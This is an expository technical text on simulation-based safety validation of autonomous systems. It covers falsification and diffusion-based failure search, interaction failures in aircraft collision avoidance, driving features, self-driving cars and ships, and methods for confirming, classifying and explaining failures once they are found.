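AST produced failures of the lander more reliably, but nearly all of them were similar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AST, because it wasn't designed to cover all failures, and Delecki and colleagues don't report which method found the most likely single failure. DiFS also needs many simulations. It used 100,000 runs on each of these two systems, while the falsification competition allows 1,500. It can also produce failures at a low rate, as on the commercial truck, where only about 3% of its samples ended in a collision.

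The lander's failures fell into two groups, each apparently caused by a roughly constant offset in the measurements that made it drift to one side. The four errors of 1.5 followed the same pattern. When errors are independent and their effects accumulate, small, steady errors in one direction are the most likely way for a failure to occur. Because independent-noise models can greatly understate the likelihood of constant offsets, the pattern of errors in such a failure is more informative than the likelihood the model assigns to it.

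One weakness of DiFS is that its samples can drift away from the disturbance model, which defines how likely each sequence is. The disturbance model supplies only the first batch of sequences. After that, the diffusion model trains largely on its own output, and no later step corrects any drift. The comparison with true failures would have revealed serious drift on the test systems, but that check isn't available for a system so reliable that random sampling finds no failures.

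DiFS also assumes a fixed initial state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection as an additional input, so one model can generate failures for many starting situations. They still train a separate model for each direction the other car can approach from. The other car behaves partly at random, so the same sensor errors may cause a collision in one run but not another. The target distribution therefore weights each sequence of errors by its chance of causing a collision.

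*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) generates the environment and the resulting run together. If one environment in a thousand can cause a failure, and one run in a thousand fails in such an environment, choosing the environment first and then the run finds a failure once in a million attempts. DiffTilt avoids this by tilting the joint distribution of environments and runs, multiplying its density by an exponential factor that favours failures.

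In the four-error example, tilting multiplies each error's density by e<sup>1.5*x*</sup> and rescales it, which gives a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5. The sum of the errors then averages 6, so half of the samples fail instead of 0.135%. To correct for the tilt, we weight a sample whose errors sum to *s* by e<sup>4.5 − 1.5*s*</sup>. At *s* = 6 the weight is about 0.011, so each such failure counts as about a hundredth of a run in an estimate of the failure probability.

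## Interaction failures that searches have found

To show that a simulated collision was an interaction failure, an engineer needs to know which parts were involved and whether any of them broke its own specification. Published studies vary in how well they establish this. The cases below involve aircraft, functions that share the controls of one car, several self-driving cars on one road, and ships.

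### Two aircraft and a five-second delay

Lee and colleagues used AST to test prototypes of ACAS X, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory to the pilot about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The advisory sets a vertical speed, such as a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. ACAS X can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction, but the version under test did not issue advisories to turn. It also sent messages to other aircraft so that two systems wouldn't direct their pilots the same way vertically.

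Every simulated aircraft carried the same prototype. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed advisories perfectly, responding five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The search could therefore influence only how the pilots flew before responding to an advisory, and their turns and airspeed changes afterwards. A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace supplied the starting positions and the likelihood of each manoeuvre.

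Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In the other 82, either the aircraft could not reach a near collision from their starting positions or the search missed one.

Random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time, but this may understate how well it works, because it had to use the same 100 starting positions. Lee and colleagues also cite nearly six million simulated encounters from the same radar-based model, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.00017. At that rate, 200,000 runs with a new starting position each time would produce about 35 near collisions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of simulations may differ in other ways, but it suggests that varying the starting position matters as much as searching hard from a fixed one.

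In several of the encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory. This is dangerous because following the advisory can then take the aircraft back through the other one's altitude. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft is descending at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) and is 60 feet above another that is flying level. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at the same rate. When the pilot starts to respond five seconds later, the aircraft is already 65 feet below the other one. The pilot pulls up at a quarter of *g*, the standard response to a first advisory, and the descent stops about three seconds later, 104 feet below the other aircraft. About 14 seconds after the advisory, the aircraft climbs back through the other one's altitude. If the pilot had ignored the advisory, it would have been about 285 feet below by then.

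In the encounter that Lee and colleagues describe in most detail, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded, so it began climbing from below the other. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot took time to respond to that too, and the near collision happened 36 seconds into the encounter.

No part of this encounter obviously broke its specification. The sensors reported correct values, and the pilot responded exactly when the pilot model required. But Lee and colleagues did not check the prototype against a written contract, and the advisory might have violated a strict enough one. A designer can allow for five seconds of steady descent much more easily than for everything the pilot might do in that time, and the search was choosing what the pilot did.

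Lee and colleagues rarely found that a near collision had a single cause. In the same encounter, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available, and the first aircraft had made two vertical manoeuvres before the advisory. In another near collision, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Others depended on a pilot manoeuvring against the advisory before complying, or suddenly diving or climbing towards an aircraft that was about to pass. The sudden manoeuvres are probably rarer in practice than in the model, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings.

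### Three aircraft that agree in pairs

For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, flying towards the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. With 1,000 runs for each of 100 starting positions, the search found near mid-air collisions from 25 of the positions. Lee and colleagues didn't use the radar data to choose these positions, and real aircraft seldom converge so neatly, so the results don't show that a third aircraft raises the risk from 18% to 25%.

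The most interesting of these failures came from the way ACAS X coordinates advisories:

1. Coordination works in pairs. For any two aircraft, the messages settle which one should pass above and which below.
2. Three aircraft, A, B and C, form three pairs, so each aircraft receives messages from two others.
3. Normally the three decisions fit together. Suppose A should pass above B, B above C, and A above C. A climbs and C descends. B receives conflicting messages, so it stays level and lets the other two go around it.
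4. The decisions can also form a loop, in which A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Now all three aircraft receive conflicting messages.
5. ACAS X gives all three the same multi-aircraft advisory, with an identical climb rate. The pilots comply, so the aircraft gain no vertical separation while they close in horizontally.

In the example that Lee and colleagues report, this led to a near collision after 38 seconds. The example had a probability density of 5.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft had too little room between the other two, occurred at 39 seconds and had a density of 1.0 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. The extra second is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so within this model the coordination failure needed flying that was much less unusual.

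Three pairs of aircraft with two possible decisions each give eight combinations, two of which are loops. In practice, loops are much rarer than two in eight. If the higher aircraft in every pair passed above, the decisions would follow the order of altitudes and could not form a loop, so a loop requires at least one pair to decide to cross.

This is a clear interaction failure. Each pair of aircraft settled on compatible directions, which is all that pairwise coordination can guarantee, and staying level is a sensible response for one aircraft that receives conflicting messages. The fault appears only when three aircraft do this at once, so no test with two aircraft could have found it.

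The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and both they and the team responsible for the older system were working on it. The rediscovery is still useful evidence about the method, because the program had no information about how coordination worked, yet it found a failure that the experts recognised as real.

### ACAS X and its predecessor

Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) using differential AST, which looks for runs in which one system fails and the other doesn't. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction (only TCAS fails, or only the prototype fails) and kept the ten best runs from each.

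| | Near collisions found | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 39 | 22 |

The second column of numbers is more informative, because several of the ten runs kept from one encounter may be variations of the same failure. If each of the 32 starting encounters had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Lee and colleagues call the result reassuring because it agrees with studies that used ordinary random sampling, but it agrees only in direction. How often a search succeeds depends on the search as well as on the aircraft, so "39% more" isn't an estimate of relative risk. Random sampling can estimate relative risk, and in the simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, a near collision was 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X, depending on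 the set of encounters.

The individual encounters are more useful to a designer than the totals. In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but at those speeds the aircraft close more than 700 feet during a five-second delay. After they crossed in altitude, ACAS X strengthened the advisory in its original direction, which now brought them together. In the TCAS simulation, neither aircraft received an advisory and they passed safely. Part of the difference could be luck, because the two simulations can sample different pilot manoeuvres once the systems behave differently. But Lee and colleagues also see a general weakness. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts (in one comparison it alerted about half as often) but leaves less time to respond when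 vertical speeds are high.

The delay caused a different problem for TCAS. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. When the pilots complied, the aircraft moved closer together vertically. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could respond, and the reversed advisories then led to a third crossing, which was a near collision.

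Tracking may also have contributed. Neither system can measure the other aircraft's vertical speed directly, so each estimates it from altitude reports in 25-foot steps. An aircraft that starts to descend at 10 feet per second can take two and a half seconds to cross one step. One of the aircraft had changed its vertical speed just before the first advisories. ACAS X uses a better tracking filter and resolved the same encounter by alerting slightly earlier, so Lee and colleagues suggest that tracking may have made the difference. They did not test this by giving TCAS the better filter.

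### Functions that share the brakes

Interaction failures can also arise inside a single vehicle. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for them in two versions of an industrial self-driving system called SafeDrive, developed by the company IEE. SafeDrive has four functions, or features:

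- cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead
- traffic sign recognition, which obeys stop signs and speed limits
- pedestrian protection, which brakes for people
- emergency braking, which brakes for other objects.

All four can brake and accelerate, so they can issue conflicting commands. For example, cruise control may accelerate to keep up with the car ahead while pedestrian protection brakes for someone stepping off the pavement. An integration component chooses between them. Giving priority to pedestrian protection is an easy choice here, but other conflicts have no fixed answer. If the car ahead speeds up to get through a light before it turns red, whether to follow it or brake depends on the speed, the distance to the light, the weather and the car behind.

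IEE's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about, and the two versions of SafeDrive differed in these rules. The search was for conflicts that the rules handled badly. Each test placed the SafeDrive car behind another car, with a pedestrian about to cross and a traffic sign further on. Their positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the density of the fog varied between tests.

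Ben Abdessalem and colleagues gave the search a separate objective for every combination of a branch in the integration component's code and one of five safety requirements. A test's score on an objective falls in stages:

| Score | What the test has achieved |
|---|---|
| above 2 | it has not yet executed the branch |
| above 1, up to 2 | it has executed the branch, but the component has not unsafely overridden the responsible feature |
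| above 0, up to 1 | the component has unsafely overridden the feature, but the car has not broken the requirement |
| 0 | the branch, the override and the violation have all occurred |

An override is unsafe if the final command is riskier than the one it replaces, as when pedestrian protection asks for 80% braking and the component sends 40%. If pedestrian protection asks for 40% and the component sends 80%, the override is safe, and the difference of 40 percentage points measures how far the test is from an unsafe override. The middle stage, which uses this measure, is new. A search that measured only the distance to the pedestrian would also favour collisions that pedestrian protection could not have prevented on its own.

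The printed formula has a small flaw, because the distance is also zero when the two commands are equal. An integration component that passed on the feature's command would therefore seem to have overridden it. This can weaken the guidance in the middle stage, but it doesn't affect the number of failures reported, because those were counted using a separate check. A test counted as a feature-interaction failure only if the complete system broke the requirement and the responsible feature, running alone in the same test, did not.

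Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared three sets of objectives, running each 20 times on each version of SafeDrive with a limit of 12 hours. The table shows the average number of failures found per run.

| Objectives | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Execute every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Execute every branch and break requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, with unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

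All three searches executed every branch of the integration component in every run, so full branch coverage was little evidence that the rules were safe. The comparison with the first row is somewhat unfair, because a search ended once it had met all its objectives, and executing every branch is much easier than breaking every requirement on every branch. The second row is the fairer baseline, and the search with unsafe overrides still found more than twice as many failures. The numbers are counts of tests, so one bad rule that led to violations of two requirements could account for two of them.

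The check with the feature running alone matches the definition of an interaction failure more closely than anything in the aircraft study. It isn't conclusive, because switching off the other three features also changes how the car approaches the pedestrian, so the remaining feature may face an easier situation. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures, with videos of both simulations. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions rather than faults in single features. They hadn't known about any of these failures and could see how to change the integration component to prevent them.

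It is debatable whether any part of SafeDrive broke its specification. The features didn't, at least in these tests. The integration component followed the engineers' rules, but the rules were inadequate. If the component's contract had said "never weaken a braking command if this leads to a collision", the same failure would count as an ordinary component fault. In many conflicts between components, nobody has written the specification that the component should have met.

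The team later turned to repairing such faults automatically. In *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier work on automated repair had mostly dealt with bugs in individual programs.

### Self-driving cars that meet each other

Most driving simulations test one self-driving car among vehicles that follow a script, which can miss failures that arise when self-driving cars interact. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car easily avoids a scripted vehicle, but collides with a second self-driving car that replaces it with the same start and destination. Each car plans around a prediction of what the other will do, and each then changes its plan in response, so both predictions may be wrong.

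The tool EVITA looks for scenarios in which self-driving cars affect one another in many different ways. It compares a car's planned path with the one from a moment earlier. If the path has changed substantially, and another car, a traffic light or a sign could explain the change, EVITA counts an interaction. It also records how the path changed, for example whether the new path ends further left or further back. A genetic algorithm then varies the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of any traffic lights. It favours scenarios with few cars and many interactions of different kinds.

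EVITA's score does not measure how close the cars came to a collision, which sets it apart from falsification. Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which takes the more usual approach of searching directly for collisions and traffic violations. They tested both tools on Baidu Apollo, a complete industrial driving system, and FrenetiX, an open-source program that only plans a car's path. The Apollo tests used a simulated city street in Sunnyvale, California, with up to five cars in EVITA's scenarios. The FrenetiX tests used five suburban and motorway maps with up to eight cars.

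With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. A type is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more cases of cars speeding and disobeying traffic lights, and slightly more of cars disobeying stop signs. With FrenetiX, it found more types of collision on all five maps, and more collisions in total on four of them. Most of the collisions happened at relative speeds of around 10 to 20 km/h, when one car failed to overtake another.

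Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this, but the Apollo results don't. On Apollo, EVITA found more than three times as many types of collision as DoppelTest, even though the two tools produced about the same number of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Something else must have contributed. Perhaps it was that EVITA is biased toward fewer cars or that it doesn't keep returning to violations it has already found.

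These collisions are weaker evidence of interaction failures than the SafeDrive ones. Cavaleri and colleagues don't establish which car was at fault, or how many of the collisions would also have happened if a scripted car had replaced one of the self-driving ones. They also don't check the parts of Apollo, such as perception and planning, against separate specifications. Some of the 53 collisions may result from ordinary planning errors that a test with a single self-driving car would also have exposed. All the cars in a scenario ran the same software, so the experiments don't show how cars from different manufacturers would interact.

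### A ship that answers one threat at a time

Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision avoidance system in co-simulation, where separate models of the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, speed control and collision avoidance run side by side and exchange values at set times. The search, a form of AST, could give each of two adversary ships up to five new waypoints during the voyage, with limits on how sharply the ships could turn. The adversary ships had no collision avoidance of their own.

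The collision avoidance system was deliberately simple. It scored the risk from each threatening ship by how soon the ship would reach its closest point, how close that would be, and how fast the two ships were approaching each other. It then responded to the ship with the highest score by cutting the throttle to half and turning to starboard (right) by a fixed angle, and ignored any others until the next assessment.

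For example, suppose one ship will pass 10 m away in 200 seconds and another 50 m away in 50 seconds, both close enough to count as threats. If they approach at the same speed and time and distance have equal weights, their scores differ only in the sum of inverse time and inverse distance, which is 1/200 + 1/10 = 0.105 for the first ship and 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 for the second. The system therefore responds to the first ship, although the second will arrive two and a half minutes sooner, and turning away from the first may mean turning towards the second.

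Sitorus and colleagues trained three reinforcement learning methods on 100 traffic situations, five times each, and counted how many of the 100 ended in a collision with the ship under test:

| Method | Average collision rate | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO, which has no such memory | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| SAC, which has no such memory | 51.8% | 43–57% |

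Sitorus and colleagues expected memory to help because the search cannot observe the full state of the simulated ships. The 1.6-percentage-point difference between the first two methods is well within the variation between training runs, so the clearer benefit of recurrent PPO is that it was more consistent. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

There is no baseline for the 66.8%. The traffic generator sets up encounters on purpose, so some of the 100 situations might have ended in a collision even if the adversaries had held their course or chosen waypoints at random. Sitorus and colleagues also don't separate collisions that required both adversaries from those that one could have caused alone. Only the first kind would exploit the rule of responding to one threat at a time.

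A second experiment gives better evidence that the search had learned to exploit the ship's reactions. Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance turn from starboard to port and changed nothing else. The trained search then caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations, down from 68. The adversaries had evidently learned to be where a starboard turn would take the ship. After further training against a mixture of both versions, the search caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. A search trained on one version of a system can make the next version look safer than it is, so the drop to 19% didn't mean that turning to port was nearly four times as safe.

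Every part of the ship seems to have worked as its designers intended. The weakness was in the design of the collision avoidance system, and Sitorus and colleagues knew about it before they started, so the study demonstrates a method more than it reveals a hidden fault. It also provides little evidence about conflicts within a ship, because the search varied only the other ships' routes, and the published examples describe collisions between ships without tracing them to parts such as the engine and the autopilot.

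### Three kinds of interaction failure

The cases fall into three groups, depending on whether the main problem was a conflict between components, a delay, or a conflict between agents.

| Case | What interacted | Did a part break its own specification? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | four driving features and the component that combines their commands | the responsible feature passed when tested alone; the combining rules were inadequate | components |
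| Altitude crossing with ACAS X | the advisory, the pilot's delay and the pilot's own manoeuvres | none identified | delay |
| Triple crossing with TCAS | altitude tracking, advisories and the pilots' delay | none identified | delay |
| Three aircraft in a loop | three pairwise decisions | no pair did | agents |
| Apollo and FrenetiX | the plans of several self-driving cars | not established | agents |
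| Ship with two adversaries | one ship's avoidance turn and the routes of two others | no, but the design had a known weakness | agents |

An engineer can classify a new failure by changing one thing and rerunning the simulation. If the requirement holds when the responsible component runs alone, the components were in conflict. If it holds when the delay is zero, the failure depended on the delay. If it holds when one of the other agents follows a fixed script or is removed, the failure depended on how the agents reacted to each other. Of these studies, only the one on SafeDrive ran such a test systematically, so the classifications in the other rows of the table are based on interpreting the encounters.

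A failure can belong to more than one group. The triple altitude crossing required both a delay and two aircraft that kept responding to each other. The cut-in described at the start, in which a car collides with another that moves into its lane 6 m ahead, is also partly a delay failure. Without the half-second perception delay, the car would have needed a gap of only 4 m and would have stopped in time. But it would also have been safe if the other driver had respected the assumption about cutting in.

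The distinction matters mainly because the repairs differ. Engineers can often fix a conflict between components in one place, as IEE's engineers found when they worked out changes to the integration component. A delay is harder to fix because it requires acting earlier on less information. If ACAS X alerted sooner, it would prevent some of the near collisions that the search found, but it would also interrupt pilots more often when there was no danger. Changing one agent may not be enough to resolve a conflict between agents. The three-aircraft loop affects both ACAS X and TCAS, and any solution requires aircraft from different operators to follow compatible rules.

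## Checking a failure once it is found

A search returns an input that makes the system violate the requirement in one simulator. Before changing the system in response, engineers need to know whether the failure recurs on replay, whether the input is legal and plausible, whether any controller could have avoided the failure, whether it is new, what caused it, and whether it also happens outside the simulator. The quickest checks come first, since a replay may take seconds and a track test may take a crew all day.

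The truck study by Warner and colleagues shows why these checks matter. In its scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, but a simple driver model collided in 40% of its random tests. AST and the diffusion method DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation in the table.

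| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-density of the errors in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST's collision rate was thirty times as high, but its collisions required errors that were much less likely, and they all followed a similar pattern.

### Replaying the failure

An exact replay needs the initial state, the random seed, the software versions and the simulator's settings as well as the disturbances. The ARCH-COMP falsification competition began replaying its entrants' counterexamples independently in 2021, and many failed this check. FalCAuN reported 49 violations of the transmission requirement AT6b in 50 attempts, but the validator confirmed none of them (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*).

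FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state machine, evaluates the requirement in discrete time, which can change the verdict. Suppose a gap must reach 15 m at some moment within 30 seconds, and a tool samples it every five seconds. If the gap is 14 m at every sample but reaches 16 m in between, the tool reports a violation that didn't happen. FalCAuN now accounts for the highest and lowest values between its control points, but not when a formula nests one temporal operator inside another. Khandait and colleagues report that the 2026 validator still couldn't confirm some of FalCAuN's results, such as those on CC4, a nested requirement on the chasing cars.

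Other mismatches in 2021 came from ordinary mistakes. Someone had copied a requirement incorrectly for Breach, and a file in the shared repository gave the brake's maximum as 350 instead of 325. The validator also had the wrong bounds for one requirement, copied from another tool, and at first rejected correct counterexamples. So when a replay fails, it is worth comparing the two set-ups before discarding the failure.

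Small numerical differences are hard to avoid, so the 2021 organisers accepted a reported violation even if the replay met the requirement by a small margin. For AT1, which limits speed to 120, they allowed a margin of 1.2. The near miss at 119.6 described earlier would have counted as a confirmed counterexample if a tool had reported it as one. This tolerance is reasonable for comparing tools, but an engineer should record such a run as a near miss.

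Some simulations give different results when rerun with the same input. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) attributes this to rounding in physics calculations, the timing of parallel processes, and randomness in the system under test. It cites experiments on driving software in which up to 74% of tests in some configurations were flaky. A single replay is therefore weak evidence of how often a failure recurs. A failure that occurs in 30% of repetitions has a 17% chance of not appearing in five replays and a 3% chance in ten. Engineers should replay such a failure at least ten times and report how often it recurs.

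### Checking that the input is legal

The legality check should use the stored input, because that is what other people will replay. In the competition's fuel-control model, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees in normal mode. The 2026 validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because they contained a throttle angle of exactly 61.2. The original values were slightly lower, but the export to a text file had rounded them up. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both the validator and the participants were right. The rounding matters because power mode begins at 61.2, so a replay from the file might test a different part of the controller.

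Checking that an input signal stays within its allowed range isn't always enough to show that the signal is valid. A throttle signal can stay between 0 and 100 and still jump more often than the rules allow. Ernst and colleagues did not check for such jumps in 2021 because the shape of a signal is harder to verify than its range.

The disturbance model in the truck study is a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so it doesn't rule out errors of any size. An error of 10 m is therefore acceptable only if it is plausible.

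### Judging whether the disturbances are plausible

Warner and colleagues report that the errors in DiFS's collisions were about as likely as errors drawn at random. AST's were far less likely, with an average log-density about 1,380 lower. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because each covers a run only up to the collision, and the collisions may have happened at different times.

AST's reward explains some of the difference. It had the usual form, except that a collision earned no bonus. A run without a collision ended with a penalty of

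α + *c* × *d*<sub>min</sub>,

where *d*<sub>min</sub> is the truck's smallest distance from another vehicle. In the main experiment α was 5,000 and *c* was 1,000, so missing by 2 m cost 7,000. AST could therefore gain by making the errors much less likely if this turned a miss into a collision. The reward also favoured early collisions, because under this noise model even a step without any error has a log-density of at most −ln(2π × 1 × 0.2) ≈ −0.23.

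The reward can't be the whole explanation, because DiFS's collisions would have scored about 1,380 higher on average under AST's reward. AST was supposed to find the most likely failure, and it evidently fell well short of that.

Training settings also had a large effect. In trials of 300 runs, a learning rate of 0.0003 led to collisions in 96% of runs, while rates of 0.001 and 0.00005 led to collisions in 3%. An engineer who had tried only 0.001 or 0.00005 would have thought the truck was much safer.

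Engineers can also compare a failing run with the disturbance model. Suppose a run has 100 steps, with one error in each of two directions at every step, and we divide each error by its standard deviation. If the errors are independent and normal, the sum of their squares should be about 200, with a standard deviation of 20, so 210 is ordinary but 400 is not. It also helps to average the errors in each direction. An average of 0.5 over 100 steps is five standard deviations from zero, although it adds only about 25 to the sum of squares. An ordinary sum with an extreme average suggests a constant offset of the kind discussed earlier.

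Warner and colleagues' upper bound on sensor errors has other gaps besides constant offsets. It covers only errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, and leaves out vehicles that the sensors miss, errors in speed or heading, and late measurements. It also assumes that smaller errors are always safer. This is usually reasonable, but an error that places the other vehicle too close might make the truck brake earlier, and removing that error could then make a collision more likely.

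Even if smaller errors are always safer, a simulated collision shows only that the specification permits dangerous errors. The real truck may still be safe, because its sensors may never produce those errors. In that case, the right response may be to tighten the specification rather than change the driving software.

### Separating avoidable from unavoidable failures

A simple test of whether a collision was avoidable compares the deceleration the vehicle needed with the most it could achieve. With a gap *g* and a closing speed *v*<sub>rel</sub>, avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of *v*<sub>rel</sub>²/(2*g*). Warner and colleagues set the truck's limit at 7 m/s² and classed four of DiFS's nine collisions as unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. They report this test only for DiFS, so the share of AST's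 collisions that were avoidable is unknown.

The result depends on when we apply the test. In the cut-in example, the second car appears 6 m ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s. The required deceleration is 8²/(2 × 6) ≈ 5.3 m/s², which is within the car's limit of 8 m/s². Half a second later, when the perception software reports the obstacle, the gap is 2 m and the required deceleration is 16 m/s². The required deceleration keeps growing as the gap closes, so nearly every rear-end collision looks unavoidable just before impact. (Some of the truck's collisions may have stayed below the limit because the vehicles touched side to side, or because the calculation used the distance between their centres.) A better test is whether braking could still have prevented the collision when the other vehicle first became visible.

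An avoidable collision isn't necessarily the planner's fault. The planner received a false position, and its response might have been right if the position had been true. Replaying the same position errors with a different planner would help to show whether the original planner was at fault.

If most failures are unavoidable, discarding them afterwards wastes a lot of simulation. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed AST's reward so that the search looks for avoidable ones. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes unsafe. For two cars driving in the same direction, the safe distance is

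*d* = *v*<sub>1</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*<sub>1</sub>) − *v*<sub>2</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>2</sub>),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the highest acceleration allowed during that time, *b*<sub>1</sub> is the least braking expected of the rear car, and *b*<sub>2</sub> is the hardest braking possible for the front car.

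Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero, because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and set both braking rates to 0.7 *g*, or 6.9 m/s². The safe distance in the cut-in example is then about 18.7 m, so a cut-in at 6 m is dangerous immediately. The car should brake at once, and its half second of inaction counts as improper. With ρ set to 0.5 seconds, the same inaction would be acceptable. Whether the car is to blame therefore depends on a value the engineer chooses, and Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these parameters carefully.

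Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. For other runs, the final penalty uses the fraction of the run in which the car behaved improperly instead of the miss distance. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because it increases the penalty when the car behaves worse, which would steer the search away from the failures it is meant to find.

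Corso and colleagues tried both rewards on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. With the ordinary reward, the car wasn't at fault in most of the collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead, a failure engineers can address.

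### Recognising repeated failures

Corso and colleagues also tried a bonus for failures that differ from those already found, to make AST return a wider variety. The bonus is proportional to the average distance between the new trajectories and those of the best earlier failures. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians, keeping 25 failures from each search.

| Failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
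|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the ordinary search had missed, and both point to weaknesses in the cars. But the bonus is based on distance in metres, so it also rewards finding the same mistake at a different place on the road.

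With hundreds of failures, engineers need a way to group them. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 of AST's collisions:

1. Write the errors in each run as a list, with one entry per time step.
2. Find the patterns that account for most of the variation between the lists, and describe each run by how much of each pattern it contains.
3. Put runs with similar descriptions in the same group, using an algorithm called *k*-means.
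4. Convert a typical description from each group back into a sequence of errors.

For example, suppose three runs have the errors (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6). Their average is (0, 2, 4), which matches the second run. Subtracting the pattern (0, 1, 2) from the average gives the first run, and adding it gives the third. Given the average and the pattern, one number per run is enough to describe all three.

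The truck's failures formed three groups. The reconstructed sequences caused a collision in every scenario that Warner and colleagues tried, so the simplification kept what was needed to cause a collision. The largest entries in the patterns came just before the collisions, which suggests that the truck was most sensitive to errors then.

The failures had a single pattern but formed three groups. This can happen because *k*-means always produces as many groups as the user requests, and principal component analysis describes how runs differ from their average, not what they have in common. The first three components explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road, so the groups are a rough summary at best. One way to test whether two groups are different failures is to fix one and see whether the other still occurs.

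### Finding the cause

The reconstructed sequences shifted the other vehicle's perceived position to the right and then to the left, but only the leftward shift was needed for a collision. An engineer could confirm this by deleting the rightward errors and replaying the run.

Delta debugging automates such deletions. It removes parts of a failing input, keeps any shorter input that still fails, and stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. Valle and colleagues describe a lift test that covers a whole day and thousands of passengers, of whom only a few may matter. Because their simulations can give different results for the same input, they repeat runs and check statistically that the shorter input causes the same kind of failure. They tested this on a lift dispatcher, a mobile robot and a robot arm, and found that the shortened inputs often reproduced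 the failure more reliably than the originals. This makes sense if the deleted parts mostly added randomness. Some of the gain could also be luck, since choosing inputs based on a few trials favours those that happened to fail. Measuring how often the final input fails in new runs would remove this bias.

Knowing what is enough to cause a failure doesn't always show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of scene elements that reproduces the failure when all the others are absent, while a necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene prevents the failure.

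In one example, a car crashes into obstacle 6 on a track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so those two obstacles are a necessary explanation, although they couldn't cause the crash by themselves.

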